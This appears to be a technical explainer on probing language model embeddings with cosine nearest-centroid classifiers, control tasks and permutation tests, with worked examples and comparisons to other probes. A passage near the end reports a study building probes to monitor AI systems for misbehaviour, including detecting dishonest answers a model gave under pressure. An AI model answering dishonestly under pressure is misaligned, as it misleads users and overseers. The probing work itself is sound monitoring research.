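# Nearest-centroid classifiers and permutation tests for probing language model embeddings

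## What the method asks of an embedding

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. For each word or word fragment in the input, it computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, and updates that vector at every layer. Researchers call these vectors embeddings, representations, or activations. They are learned during training, and a single number within one rarely stands for anything a person could name. Finding out whether a model's embeddings carry information about part of speech, emotion, or the truth of a statement therefore requires some kind of test.

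A nearest-centroid classifier averages the embeddings of labeled texts in each category, then gives each new text the label whose average points in the direction most similar to that of the text's embedding. Researchers count how often that label is right. In a permutation test, they shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure many times to see how often it succeeds by chance. They often run both on only part of the embedding to compare how well different parts predict the labels.

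### From text to a table of vectors

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer then adds two updates. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the embedding at layer $\ell$ as

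$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity. In words: the new vector is the old one plus what attention adds plus what the MLP adds. The embedding at layer 20 is therefore the starting vector plus the output of forty modules. It has the same number of coordinates, $d$, as at layer 1, often several thousand.

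The same word gets different embeddings in different sentences because attention mixes in information from the surrounding words. *A Framework for Deductive Semantic Content Analysis at Scale in Science Education* (Mjaaland, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "bank", whose vector differs between sentences about rivers and sentences about investment.

Often the thing with a label is a whole sentence, which has one vector per token, and the researcher has to boil these down to a single vector. This is pooling. The plainest version is the mean over the $T$ tokens,

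$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t .$$

Another option is to keep only the last token's vector, since in a model that processes text from left to right, only the last position can depend on the entire text. The choice matters because if one word out of forty carries the property, a mean will dilute it.

After pooling, the data form a table with one row per example, $d$ columns of numbers and a column for the label. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, built such a table from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. For models that predict the next word, they took the embedding of the token just before a content word and used that word as the label. They merged inflections, so "say", "says" and "said" share a label, and kept only words with at least 1,000 examples. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic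 traits internally?* (2026) uses only two labels, conventional and idiomatic, and repeats its analysis at every layer.

### The working vocabulary

A probe is a classifier that a researcher applies to the embeddings of a frozen model (one whose weights no longer change) to test whether a property can be read from them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the approach, writes it as a function

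$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat z,$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the embedding of text $x$ at layer $l$ and $\hat z$ is the predicted property. Many probes have weights of their own, which the researcher tunes until the errors on the training examples are small. A nearest-centroid probe skips the tuning and only takes averages.

Those averages are the centroids. The centroid of class $k$ is the sum of the embeddings of its $n_k$ training examples, divided by $n_k$:

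$$c_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h_i .$$

To compare a new embedding with a centroid, the method uses cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(h, c_k) = \frac{h \cdot c_k}{\|h\|\,\|c_k\|}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths. The predicted label is the $k$ whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity with the embedding.

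Suppose embeddings had two coordinates. Two training nouns are at (3, 1) and (5, 1), so the noun centroid is (4, 1). Two training verbs are at (1, 2) and (1, 4), so the verb centroid is (1, 3). A held-out word has the embedding (2, 1). Its cosine similarity is about 0.98 with the noun centroid and about 0.71 with the verb centroid, so the classifier labels it "noun".

A subspace is a set of directions within the full space, together with everything one can reach by combining them. To write one down, choose $r$ directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and make them the columns of a matrix $U$. The projection of an embedding onto the subspace is

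$$h_U = U U^\top h .$$

To compute $UU^\top h$, we measure how far $h$ extends along each of the $r$ chosen directions, then rebuild a vector from those amounts alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of directions tied to the language a text is written in, uses the same formula for removal. It computes $h' = h - \lambda UU^\top h$, which at $\lambda = 1$ removes everything inside the subspace and leaves the rest.

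If we project the toy example onto its first coordinate, every vector points the same way, every cosine is 1, and the rule cannot choose a class. Centring, which means first subtracting a mean vector from every embedding, breaks the tie. The mean of the four training words is (2.5, 2). After subtracting it, the held-out word has a first coordinate of −0.5, against 1.5 for the noun centroid and −1.5 for the verb centroid, so the rule labels the word a verb. With both coordinates, the centred word is still labelled a noun, but narrowly (cosines of 0.12 and −0.12). The projection changes the label because it discards the second coordinate, which made the word a noun.

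### The procedure in order

1. Collect embeddings. The researcher picks a model, a layer, a pooling rule and a body of text. This settles what the result will be about, and a finding at layer 12 need not hold at layer 30.
2. Choose labels. Which property is under test? Labels tend to bring company: Barez and colleagues point out that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe can seem to detect the one while relying on the other.
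3. Form centroids, from training examples only. Where does each category lie on average?
4. Classify the held-out examples. Do the differences between the averages carry over to examples that played no part in making them? The share of correct labels is the accuracy. Usually the researcher rotates which examples sit out, a scheme called cross-validation.
5. Shuffle the labels and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. What accuracy does this exact pipeline reach when the labels have nothing to do with the embeddings?
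6. Project the embeddings onto a subspace and repeat. How well does this part of the embedding support the same classification?

*ParaGeo* (2026) studies paralinguistic variation, meaning the features of speech other than the words, using 590 records that cover eight sentences and 80 labels. Each round of the analysis held out one sentence, computed a centroid for every label from the other seven, and classified the held-out records by cosine similarity to the centroids. The full centred vectors gave 69 correct labels (11.7%), and the vectors projected onto a fitted subspace gave 56 (9.5%).

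The full vectors reached 11.7% accuracy, roughly nine times the 1.25% (about seven records) expected from guessing evenly among 80 labels. The 1.25% is only a rough baseline because it ignores which labels actually occur with each sentence. The permutation reference in *ParaGeo* takes that into account. The full and projected vectors differ by thirteen records out of 590, but the two percentages alone are not enough to judge how much that difference matters.

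Steps 5 and 6 also work with other kinds of probe. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance and that the original probes consistently beat them. The original probes also generally beat probes trained on a random 64-dimensional projection of the same embeddings. A random projection is a useful comparison for a chosen subspace, because a good score in that subspace means little if random directions score as well.

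### Where the pieces came from

The centroid rule is decades older than today's language models and began in text retrieval, where a document was a vector of word weights. In Rocchio's relevance feedback, from the early 1970s, a user marks some search results as relevant. According to Stanford NLP's online textbook, the system then moves the query some distance toward the centroid of the relevant documents and away from the centroid of the others. Removing the query and keeping one centroid per category produces a classifier. Stanford NLP's *Rocchio classification* uses Euclidean distance for this classifier and gives cosine similarity as an alternative.

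Testing by pattern similarity, and repeating the test in restricted regions, has a clear precedent in brain imaging. For *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures. They split each person's scanning runs into even and odd halves and subtracted the mean response across categories. They then checked whether, say, the chair pattern from one half correlated better with the other half's chair pattern than with its shoe pattern. (A correlation is the cosine similarity of two vectors after subtracting from each the average of its own coordinates.) The same-category correlation was higher in 96% of pairwise comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

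Their next analysis resembles the subspace step. They left out the parts of cortex that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, and accuracy barely changed, at 94%. Using only the small region that responded most to faces, they still got 83%. Information about a category was therefore available well outside the region that seemed to specialise in it. Correlation classifiers of this kind became standard, and Hebart, Görgen and Haynes (2015) packaged them with cross-validation in open-source software, *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*.

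Machine learning came to centroids separately, first through nearest-class-mean classifiers and then through prototypical networks. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) wanted to recognise new classes from a few examples, so they represented each class by the mean of its embedded examples and picked the nearest mean. They trained the network so that class means would work well, which makes the success of centroids there partly a matter of design. A probe uses the embeddings of a frozen language model unchanged, so if centroids succeed, that is an empirical finding about those embeddings.

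Embeddings often work well with nearest-centroid classification. Mjaaland and colleagues sorted 2,899 survey answers from physics students using centroids built from about 1–2% of the data. The resulting classifications agreed closely with those of expert human coders when every answer had to go into one of the main categories, but less closely when answers could also fall under "other".

Belinkov traces probing to two studies from 2015, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on static word embeddings, an older kind that gives each word one fixed vector. Others soon extended the idea to sentence embeddings and to the hidden layers of translation systems. Most of this work used trained classifiers, but Avidan and colleagues found that the accuracy of the centroid rule closely tracks that of a trained linear classifier.

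### Present, decodable, used

People say that a model "encodes" a property, and the word can cover at least three claims of very different strength.

Information about a property is present in an embedding if the two are statistically dependent, so that knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. This means that the mutual information $I(z;h)$ is greater than zero. The definition doesn't involve a classifier, and it is easy to satisfy. For example, if one could reconstruct a sentence word for word from its embedding, then every property of the sentence would be present.

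Information is decodable by a given rule if that rule recovers it above chance from examples it has not seen. If class A has embeddings at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), checking whether the two coordinates share a sign classifies every example correctly. But both centroids are at (0, 0), which has no direction, so the cosine rule is useless. Real embeddings are rarely this extreme, but *DirectProbe* (2021) warns that even a linear classifier, the usual compromise, may mischaracterise embeddings whose classes need a curved boundary. A chance-level score therefore means that the cosine rule failed, but the information may still be there.

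A classifier's success supports a safer inference than its failure. If a rule reliably beats chance on properly held-out examples, there must be some dependence between embedding and label. That dependence may come from a correlated property, such as word frequency, and may not be a result of training. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded a good deal of information from randomised versions of a model.

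Some researchers require stronger evidence before they use the word "encode". *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models handle questions about cause and effect, requires that a linear readout recover the right answer, and the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the causal direction. It also requires that control readouts, including one along a random direction, stay at chance. Meeting these requirements rules out many simple explanations, but it still shows only that the answer can be decoded.

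A model uses information in an embedding if its output depends on that information. A probe's accuracy cannot establish this, because the researcher adds the probe and the model runs the same without it. Barez and colleagues note that an embedding can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applied a probe to the final layer, only on trials where the model had answered incorrectly. In one condition, the probe still identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

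Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to where a model uses information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, while the causal effect centred on layer 5. Finding that layer required interventions, in which researchers alter the embedding and observe how the output changes.

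Neuroscientists ran into the same problem earlier. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) gave the name "decoder's dictum" to the idea that if we can decode something from brain activity, the brain represents it, and they argued that this is false. For example, most cells in the brain area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, yet motion can be decoded more accurately from scans of the primary visual cortex. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly give the primary visual cortex the larger role in representing motion.

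## How the cosine nearest-centroid classifier works and why it is chosen

### From cosine similarity to a boundary

The cosine rule gives an embedding $h$ the label of the class whose centroid $c_k$ scores highest on cosine similarity:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \frac{h\cdot c_k}{\|h\|\,\|c_k\|}.$$

The length $\|h\|$ appears in every class's score. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot change which one is largest, so it drops out, and the rule becomes

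$$\hat y = \arg\max_k\; h\cdot \hat c_k, \qquad \hat c_k = \frac{c_k}{\|c_k\|}.$$

The classifier rescales each centroid to length 1, takes its dot product with the embedding, and picks the class with the largest result. The centroids' lengths do not cancel, because they differ between classes, so skipping the rescaling can produce the wrong label. Suppose the centroids of classes A and B are (10, 1) and (8, −1), and a new embedding equals B's centroid. Its plain dot product is 79 with A's centroid and 65 with B's, so it gets the label A only because A's centroid is longer.

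For two classes, A wins when $h\cdot\hat c_A$ exceeds $h\cdot\hat c_B$, which is the same as

$$h\cdot(\hat c_A-\hat c_B) > 0.$$

The boundary is the set of points where the left side equals zero. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane (the flat equivalent) in several thousand. The zero vector always satisfies the equation, so the boundary passes through the origin. With more than two classes, each pair has such a boundary, and each class's region is a wedge that starts at the origin and widens outwards.

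So the rule is an ordinary linear classifier, except that Avidan and colleagues use these unit-length centroids as the weight vectors instead of learning the weights through training.

### What other simple probes estimate

Several other probes also separate two classes with a flat boundary, but they differ in what they estimate from the training examples. In the table, $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary, separately and together, among examples of the same class.

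| Probe | What it estimates | Score for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine nearest centroid | A mean direction for each class | $h\cdot(\hat c_A-\hat c_B)$ |
| Euclidean nearest centroid | A mean point for each class | $(h-\tfrac{c_A+c_B}{2})\cdot(c_A-c_B)$ |
| Difference of means (mass-mean) | One direction, from one class mean to the other | $h\cdot(c_A-c_B)$, plus a threshold |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | The class means and a covariance matrix that the classes share | $h\cdot\Sigma^{-1}(c_A-c_B)+b$ |
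| Logistic regression | The weights that make the training labels most probable | $h\cdot w+b$ |

Euclidean nearest centroid assigns an embedding $h$ to the class whose centroid $c_k$ is closest in ordinary distance. The squared distance expands to $\|h\|^2 - 2h\cdot c_k + \|c_k\|^2$. The first term is the same for every class, so the classifier picks the class with the largest value of $h\cdot c_k - \tfrac12\|c_k\|^2$. The boundary between two classes is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining their centroids, and it need not pass through the origin.

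Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed the mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*, which studies how models represent true and false statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They were concerned about cases where an unrelated feature varies along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. In these cases, logistic regression tilts its weight vector to reduce interference from the unrelated feature. This helps separate the training examples, but the vector no longer points along the truth direction, while the difference between the two class means still does.

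Marks and Tegmark's probe fixes a direction and leaves the threshold to the user. They centre the data and use zero as the threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) puts the threshold halfway between the two projected class means, which turns the probe into the Euclidean nearest-centroid rule.

LDA models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. Its weights are the difference between the class means multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$. As *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) explains, this gives less weight to directions in which embeddings vary strongly for reasons unrelated to the label. The same result comes from whitening the data first (rescaling them so that the within-class spread is equal in every direction) and then taking the difference of means.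 Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression also finds the LDA direction when given unlimited data from two such Gaussians. In practice the two directions can differ, because logistic regression models only the labels and makes no assumption about how the embeddings in each class are distributed.

Many of the comparisons between the simpler estimate and other probes use AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Marks and Tegmark ran transfer tests, training a probe on one set of statements and testing it on others. Mass-mean probes did worse than the alternatives on the smallest LLaMA-2 model and about as well on the two larger ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) finds that two centroids match a trained probe at classifying whether a model's answer is correct.

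*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports less favorable results for the difference of means. LDA beat it by only 0.002 AUROC over 54 easy comparisons, but by 0.117 over 22 hard ones. In some of the hard cases, the difference of means dropped while logistic regression did as well as ever, so a linear probe could recover information that the contrast between centroids missed. With 400 training examples in more than 2,000 dimensions, these probes could fit the training set perfectly. But logistic regression also scored exactly 1.0 on held-out data in 67% of cases, so its advantage on the hard cases does not seem to come from overfitting.

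The advantage can reverse when the test text differs from the training text. In the medical study, difference-of-means probes outscored logistic regression on one shifted register for all four models, by an average of 0.070 AUROC. The gaps elsewhere were small. One possible explanation is that part of what logistic regression learns is specific to the training set. For much the same reason, Marks and Tegmark apply their covariance correction only when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

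### One embedding, two labels

Return to the centroids A (10, 1) and B (8, −1), and let the new embedding be (8.2, 0.4).

| Rule | A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine similarity | 0.9987 | 0.9851 | A |
| Euclidean distance | 1.90 | 1.41 | B |
| Cosine similarity after subtracting (9, 0) | −0.32 | 0.32 | B |

The new point's first coordinate, 8.2, is close to B's, while its second, 0.4, is closer to A's. The two rules give different results because they weight the coordinates differently. Rescaling the centroids to length 1 gives about (0.995, 0.100) and (0.992, −0.124), which differ by (0.003, 0.224), so the raw cosine result depends almost entirely on the second coordinate. For the Euclidean rule, the difference is (2, 2), so both coordinates count equally.

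Subtracting (9, 0) moves the centroids to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the test point to (−0.8, 0.4), and the cosine rule now agrees with the Euclidean rule. With two classes, subtracting the point halfway between the centroids always has this effect. It makes the centroids opposite and equally long, so the cosine boundary becomes the perpendicular bisector of the line between them, which is also the Euclidean boundary. With three or more classes, the two rules can disagree even after centring.

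Researchers often subtract the average of all training examples, but this can cause errors when the classes differ in size. With 90 examples of A and 10 of B, that average is (9.8, 0.8), which is close to A's centroid. The boundary after centring passes through this average, so an A example that falls only slightly short of A's centroid gets the label B. Subtracting the average of the two centroids avoids this.

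The centroids alone do not show whether raw cosine was wrong to choose A. If both classes spread equally in every direction, B is the better guess. But suppose that within each class the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. Being 0.8 below the midpoint on the first coordinate is then weak evidence for B, while being 0.4 above it on the second is strong evidence for A. LDA gives the coordinates weights of 0.5 and 8, so the score for A over B is $0.5(-0.8)+8(0.4)=2.8$, and the label is A. Centring changes what the rule measures, and whether that helps depends on the data.

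### Where cosine similarity goes wrong

The two centroids in the example point in nearly the same direction because both contain the large shared mean (9, 0). Researchers call embeddings that crowd into a narrow range of directions anisotropic. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity of 500 random pairs of embeddings from each of three chat models. The average was 0.346 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.618 for Qwen-3-8B and 0.205 for Mistral-7B. Vectors scattered evenly around the origin would average about zero. When all the cosines share a positive baseline like this, the label depends on small differences between them.

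A direction shared by embeddings can also make their cosine similarity depend on irrelevant properties. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between two texts' averaged token embeddings depends on the texts' relative lengths. For code in different programming languages, embedded with CodeLlama-7B, the length ratio alone accounted for 72% of the variation in cosine similarity. For English sentences and their translations in Mistral-7B, it accounted for 23% with French and 33% with German. If one class in a probing dataset tends to have longer texts, a cosine classifier could succeed partly by sorting texts by length.

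Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, give a more general reason to be cautious about raw cosines. They represented each sentence in two ways, by the average of its token embeddings and by the embedding of a special summary token. In Electra and DeBERTa, these two vectors were almost at right angles, yet linear probes did about equally well with either across a benchmark of 216 tasks. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were close, but probes performed very differently on them. In Electra, a system trained to detect sentence structure from one kind of vector also worked on the other. One possible explanation is that each kind of vector has its own large constant offset, which dominates the cosine but has little effect on a probe that can learn to ignore it.

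Centring removes a shared offset, but Sun and colleagues found a case where cosine similarity still performed poorly after centring. They gave each chat model 30 personas (characters to play), ran 600 conversations per model, and tried to recover the persona from the embeddings with a trained linear probe and with a nearest-neighbour rule, in which the ten training examples with the highest cosine similarity vote on the label. The linear probe reached an AUC of 0.972 on Llama, 0.733 on Qwen and 0.804 on Mistral, compared with 0.771, 0.556 and 0.574 for the cosine rule. Centring changed the cosine results by less than 0.005.

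These results are for neighbours rather than centroids, and averaging removes much of the noise that single neighbours keep, but they still point to a limitation both rules share. Cosine similarity sums products over all coordinates, so those with the largest values contribute most, whether or not they relate to the label. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of truth probes, fewer than 100 directions held most of the variation in an 8,192-dimensional space. Centring removes the constant part of a dominant direction but leaves its variation. In the worked example with unequal variances, an embedding at (7, 1) matches A perfectly on the informative second coordinate, but centring moves it to (−2, 1) and the cosine rule labels it B.

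Sun and colleagues tested this by projecting the embeddings onto ten directions before computing cosines. Taking the ten from the trained probe's weights raised AUC by 0.10 to 0.14, while using the ten directions of greatest variance lowered it slightly. Removing up to 25 of the highest-variance directions did not help either, so the persona signal probably competed with unrelated variation along many dimensions, not just a few high-variance ones. The gap between the linear probe and the cosine rule was much smaller on single-sentence sentiment, at 0.03 to 0.09, so cosine does not necessarily do badly on other tasks.

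The third limitation is that cosine ignores vector length. If one class clusters around (2, 1) and another around (4, 2), their centroids point in the same direction, so raw cosine does not separate the classes, however tight the clusters are. Klubička and Kelleher's *Probing with Noise* (2022) argues that an embedding holds information in both its dimensions and its length, and tests the two separately on GloVe (static word vectors) and BERT (an early transformer). The follow-up *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) describes the two manipulations. Researchers erase the information in length by rescaling each vector to a random length within the range found in the dataset. They erase everything else by replacing the coordinates with random values and restoring the original length. If a probe still beats a random baseline after the second manipulation, length must carry some information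 about the label.

In the three chat models, the standard deviation of embedding length was only 9% to 11% of the mean, so length could carry some information, but not much. Centring also recovers part of that information. For example, subtracting (3, 1.5) from the two clusters above moves them to (−1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). These point in opposite directions, so cosine separates them easily.

### Why use a rule with no fitted weights?

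Despite these weaknesses, the usual argument for the cosine rule is that it is less able to learn the task itself than a more flexible probe. A probe with many adjustable weights can learn the task from its training labels and use the embeddings only to tell examples apart. Its accuracy is then weak evidence of how the model organises the information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, at the frequencies of the real tags, and used it wherever that word occurred. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its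 tag. The best possible score therefore depends on how many test words also occur in the training text. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

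The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. The larger network also learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the meaningful ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is poor evidence that ELMo arranges words by part of speech. Cutting it to ten hidden units lowered its accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point and made memorising much harder. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

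The pattern was worse on a second task, where the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control version assigned each word to itself, the first word or the last word, by a random choice made once per vocabulary item. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relied on it. If so, the small accuracy advantage does not show that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

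Hewitt and Liang did not test centroids, but the nearest-centroid rule would probably struggle on their control task. Each control class is a random set of words, and the average of many unrelated words is close to the average of the whole vocabulary. All 45 centroids would therefore be similar, and cosine similarity would have little to distinguish them by. A very common word could still pull its class's centroid towards itself, so accuracy might stay above chance. A linear probe can instead learn weights that pick out the members of each class, and it reached 71.2% accuracy on the control task.

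The classifier has no fitted weights, but it still depends on the labels because its centroids are averages of labelled examples. With one training example per class, each centroid is that class's example. There is no regularisation strength or stopping time to tune, so two researchers who use the same data, pooling and centring get the same answer. Recomputing the averages also takes little enough computation to repeat for thousands of label shuffles.

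Control tasks are still used, with designs adapted to newer questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes embeddings from a model's written-out reasoning, inserts them where the model has to answer directly, and trains probes to predict which insertions lead to success. Embeddings from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives every embedding at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among embeddings at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so their predictions depended on more than position.

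### The case for stronger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view: always use the most accurate probe available. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information $I(T;R)$ between a property $T$ and an embedding $R$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R),$$

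where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the embedding, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average loss, measured as cross-entropy. A better probe has a smaller loss and brings the bound closer to the truth. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe has "just learned the task" rests on a false choice, because a probe can learn the task from embeddings only if the embeddings carry the information.

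This objection applies fully to the centroid rule. The rule misses information that the class means do not reflect, as in the four-point case where both centroids are at the origin. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, it missed some of the information that logistic regression detected. Its score is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much information an embedding contains.

But the same paper gives the best reason to measure something other than mutual information. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a very good model from the raw text. People hope to learn from probing how accessible the model has made the information, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition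 of ease of extraction. Their experiments also show how little context can add on an easy task. For part of speech, only five of eleven languages had a higher estimate with BERT than with a control that uses only the word's identity.

A fixed rule such as nearest centroid measures only whether the class averages point in usefully different directions, which is one narrow kind of accessibility. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a broader measure. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings, including the bits needed for the probe itself, so a probe's complexity counts against it. The paper used the same tasks as Hewitt and Liang and avoided the tuning that selectivity requires.

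*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe. It obtained labels by prompting the language model, with no separate classifier on top, and still scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. The paper also had other evidence that the method added little learning of its own. Representations that make words easy to identify also make random word labels easy to learn. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to look more closely at what a probe is using, but it does not prove that all of the probe's accuracy comes from its own learning.

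### When one class has only a few examples

A rule without fitted weights seems well suited to cases with very few training examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied probes trained on few positive examples, because anyone monitoring an AI system for rare misbehaviour will have plenty of ordinary examples and very few confirmed bad ones. They used probes on Gemma-2-9b to detect spam emails and probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect dishonest answers. The model gave these dishonest answers under pressure, to questions it had answered correctly without pressure.

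They compared 13 probes from four families. The cosine probe scores an embedding by its similarity to the positive centroid minus its similarity to the negative one:

$$s(h)=\cos(h,\bar a^+)-\cos(h,\bar a^-).$$

The linear probes were logistic regressions. A third family passed the embedding through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents it with a few active features out of many thousands. It then fitted a linear probe to the 1,024 features that differed most between the classes. An attention probe learned how much weight to give each token. The other three families each came in four versions, each with a different way of pooling the tokens.

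With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of an equal number raised AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost vanished. These averages don't show how much the cosine probe gained. It probably has less to gain from more negatives, because they make only the negative centroid more precise, and the positive centroid is still an average of three emails.

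In the appendix, attention probes had lower AUC than the other probes when negatives far outnumbered positives. On balanced data, they often caught a large share of the spam while flagging only 1% of legitimate emails. The probe families differed most clearly when GPT-4o-mini wrote extra spam to enlarge the positive class. Sparse-autoencoder probes kept improving even when synthetic emails brought the class to 10 or 20 times its original size. Linear probes improved moderately and then levelled off, while cosine probes got significantly worse as the share of synthetic emails grew.

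Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the synthetic emails were too alike and pulled the centroid towards themselves. This is plausible, because expanding a set of three real emails twentyfold makes 57 of the 60 emails synthetic, and each counts as much as a real one in the average. Near-duplicates do less damage to logistic regression, where an example has little further effect on the fit once it is classified confidently. For a centroid classifier, a few varied, real examples are probably more useful than many similar ones.

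### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Most of the trouble with cosine similarity comes from treating every direction in the embedding space alike. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, study a version that takes the spread of the data into account. For two probes with weight vectors $u$ and $v$, it is

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,v}},$$

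where $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the covariance of all the data on which one wants to compare them, both classes together. The top line is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so the whole expression is simply the correlation between those scores.

The probes $u=(1,5)$ and $v=(1,-5)$ point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine of −0.92. If the data vary only along the first coordinate, the second coordinate adds the same constant to all of each probe's scores, so the two probes rank the examples identically and their Mahalanobis cosine is 1.

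Ying and colleagues wanted to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on another. They measured its similarity to a reference probe trained on the second dataset, then checked how closely that similarity tracked the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit on similarity accounts for.

| Setting | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
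|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Gender classification, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| General language tasks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.057 |

They also explain why AUROC rises almost linearly with the Mahalanobis cosine. Let $s$ be the distance between the class means along a probe's direction, divided by the standard deviation within classes. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the classes are equally large, AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe is close to $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. As $s$ grows, both rise steeply and then flatten at similar rates. At $s=1$ the cosine is 0.45 and AUROC is 0.76. At $s=2$ they are 0.71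 and 0.92, and at $s=3$ they are 0.83 and 0.98. In all three cases, AUROC is 0.5 plus a little under 0.6 times the cosine.

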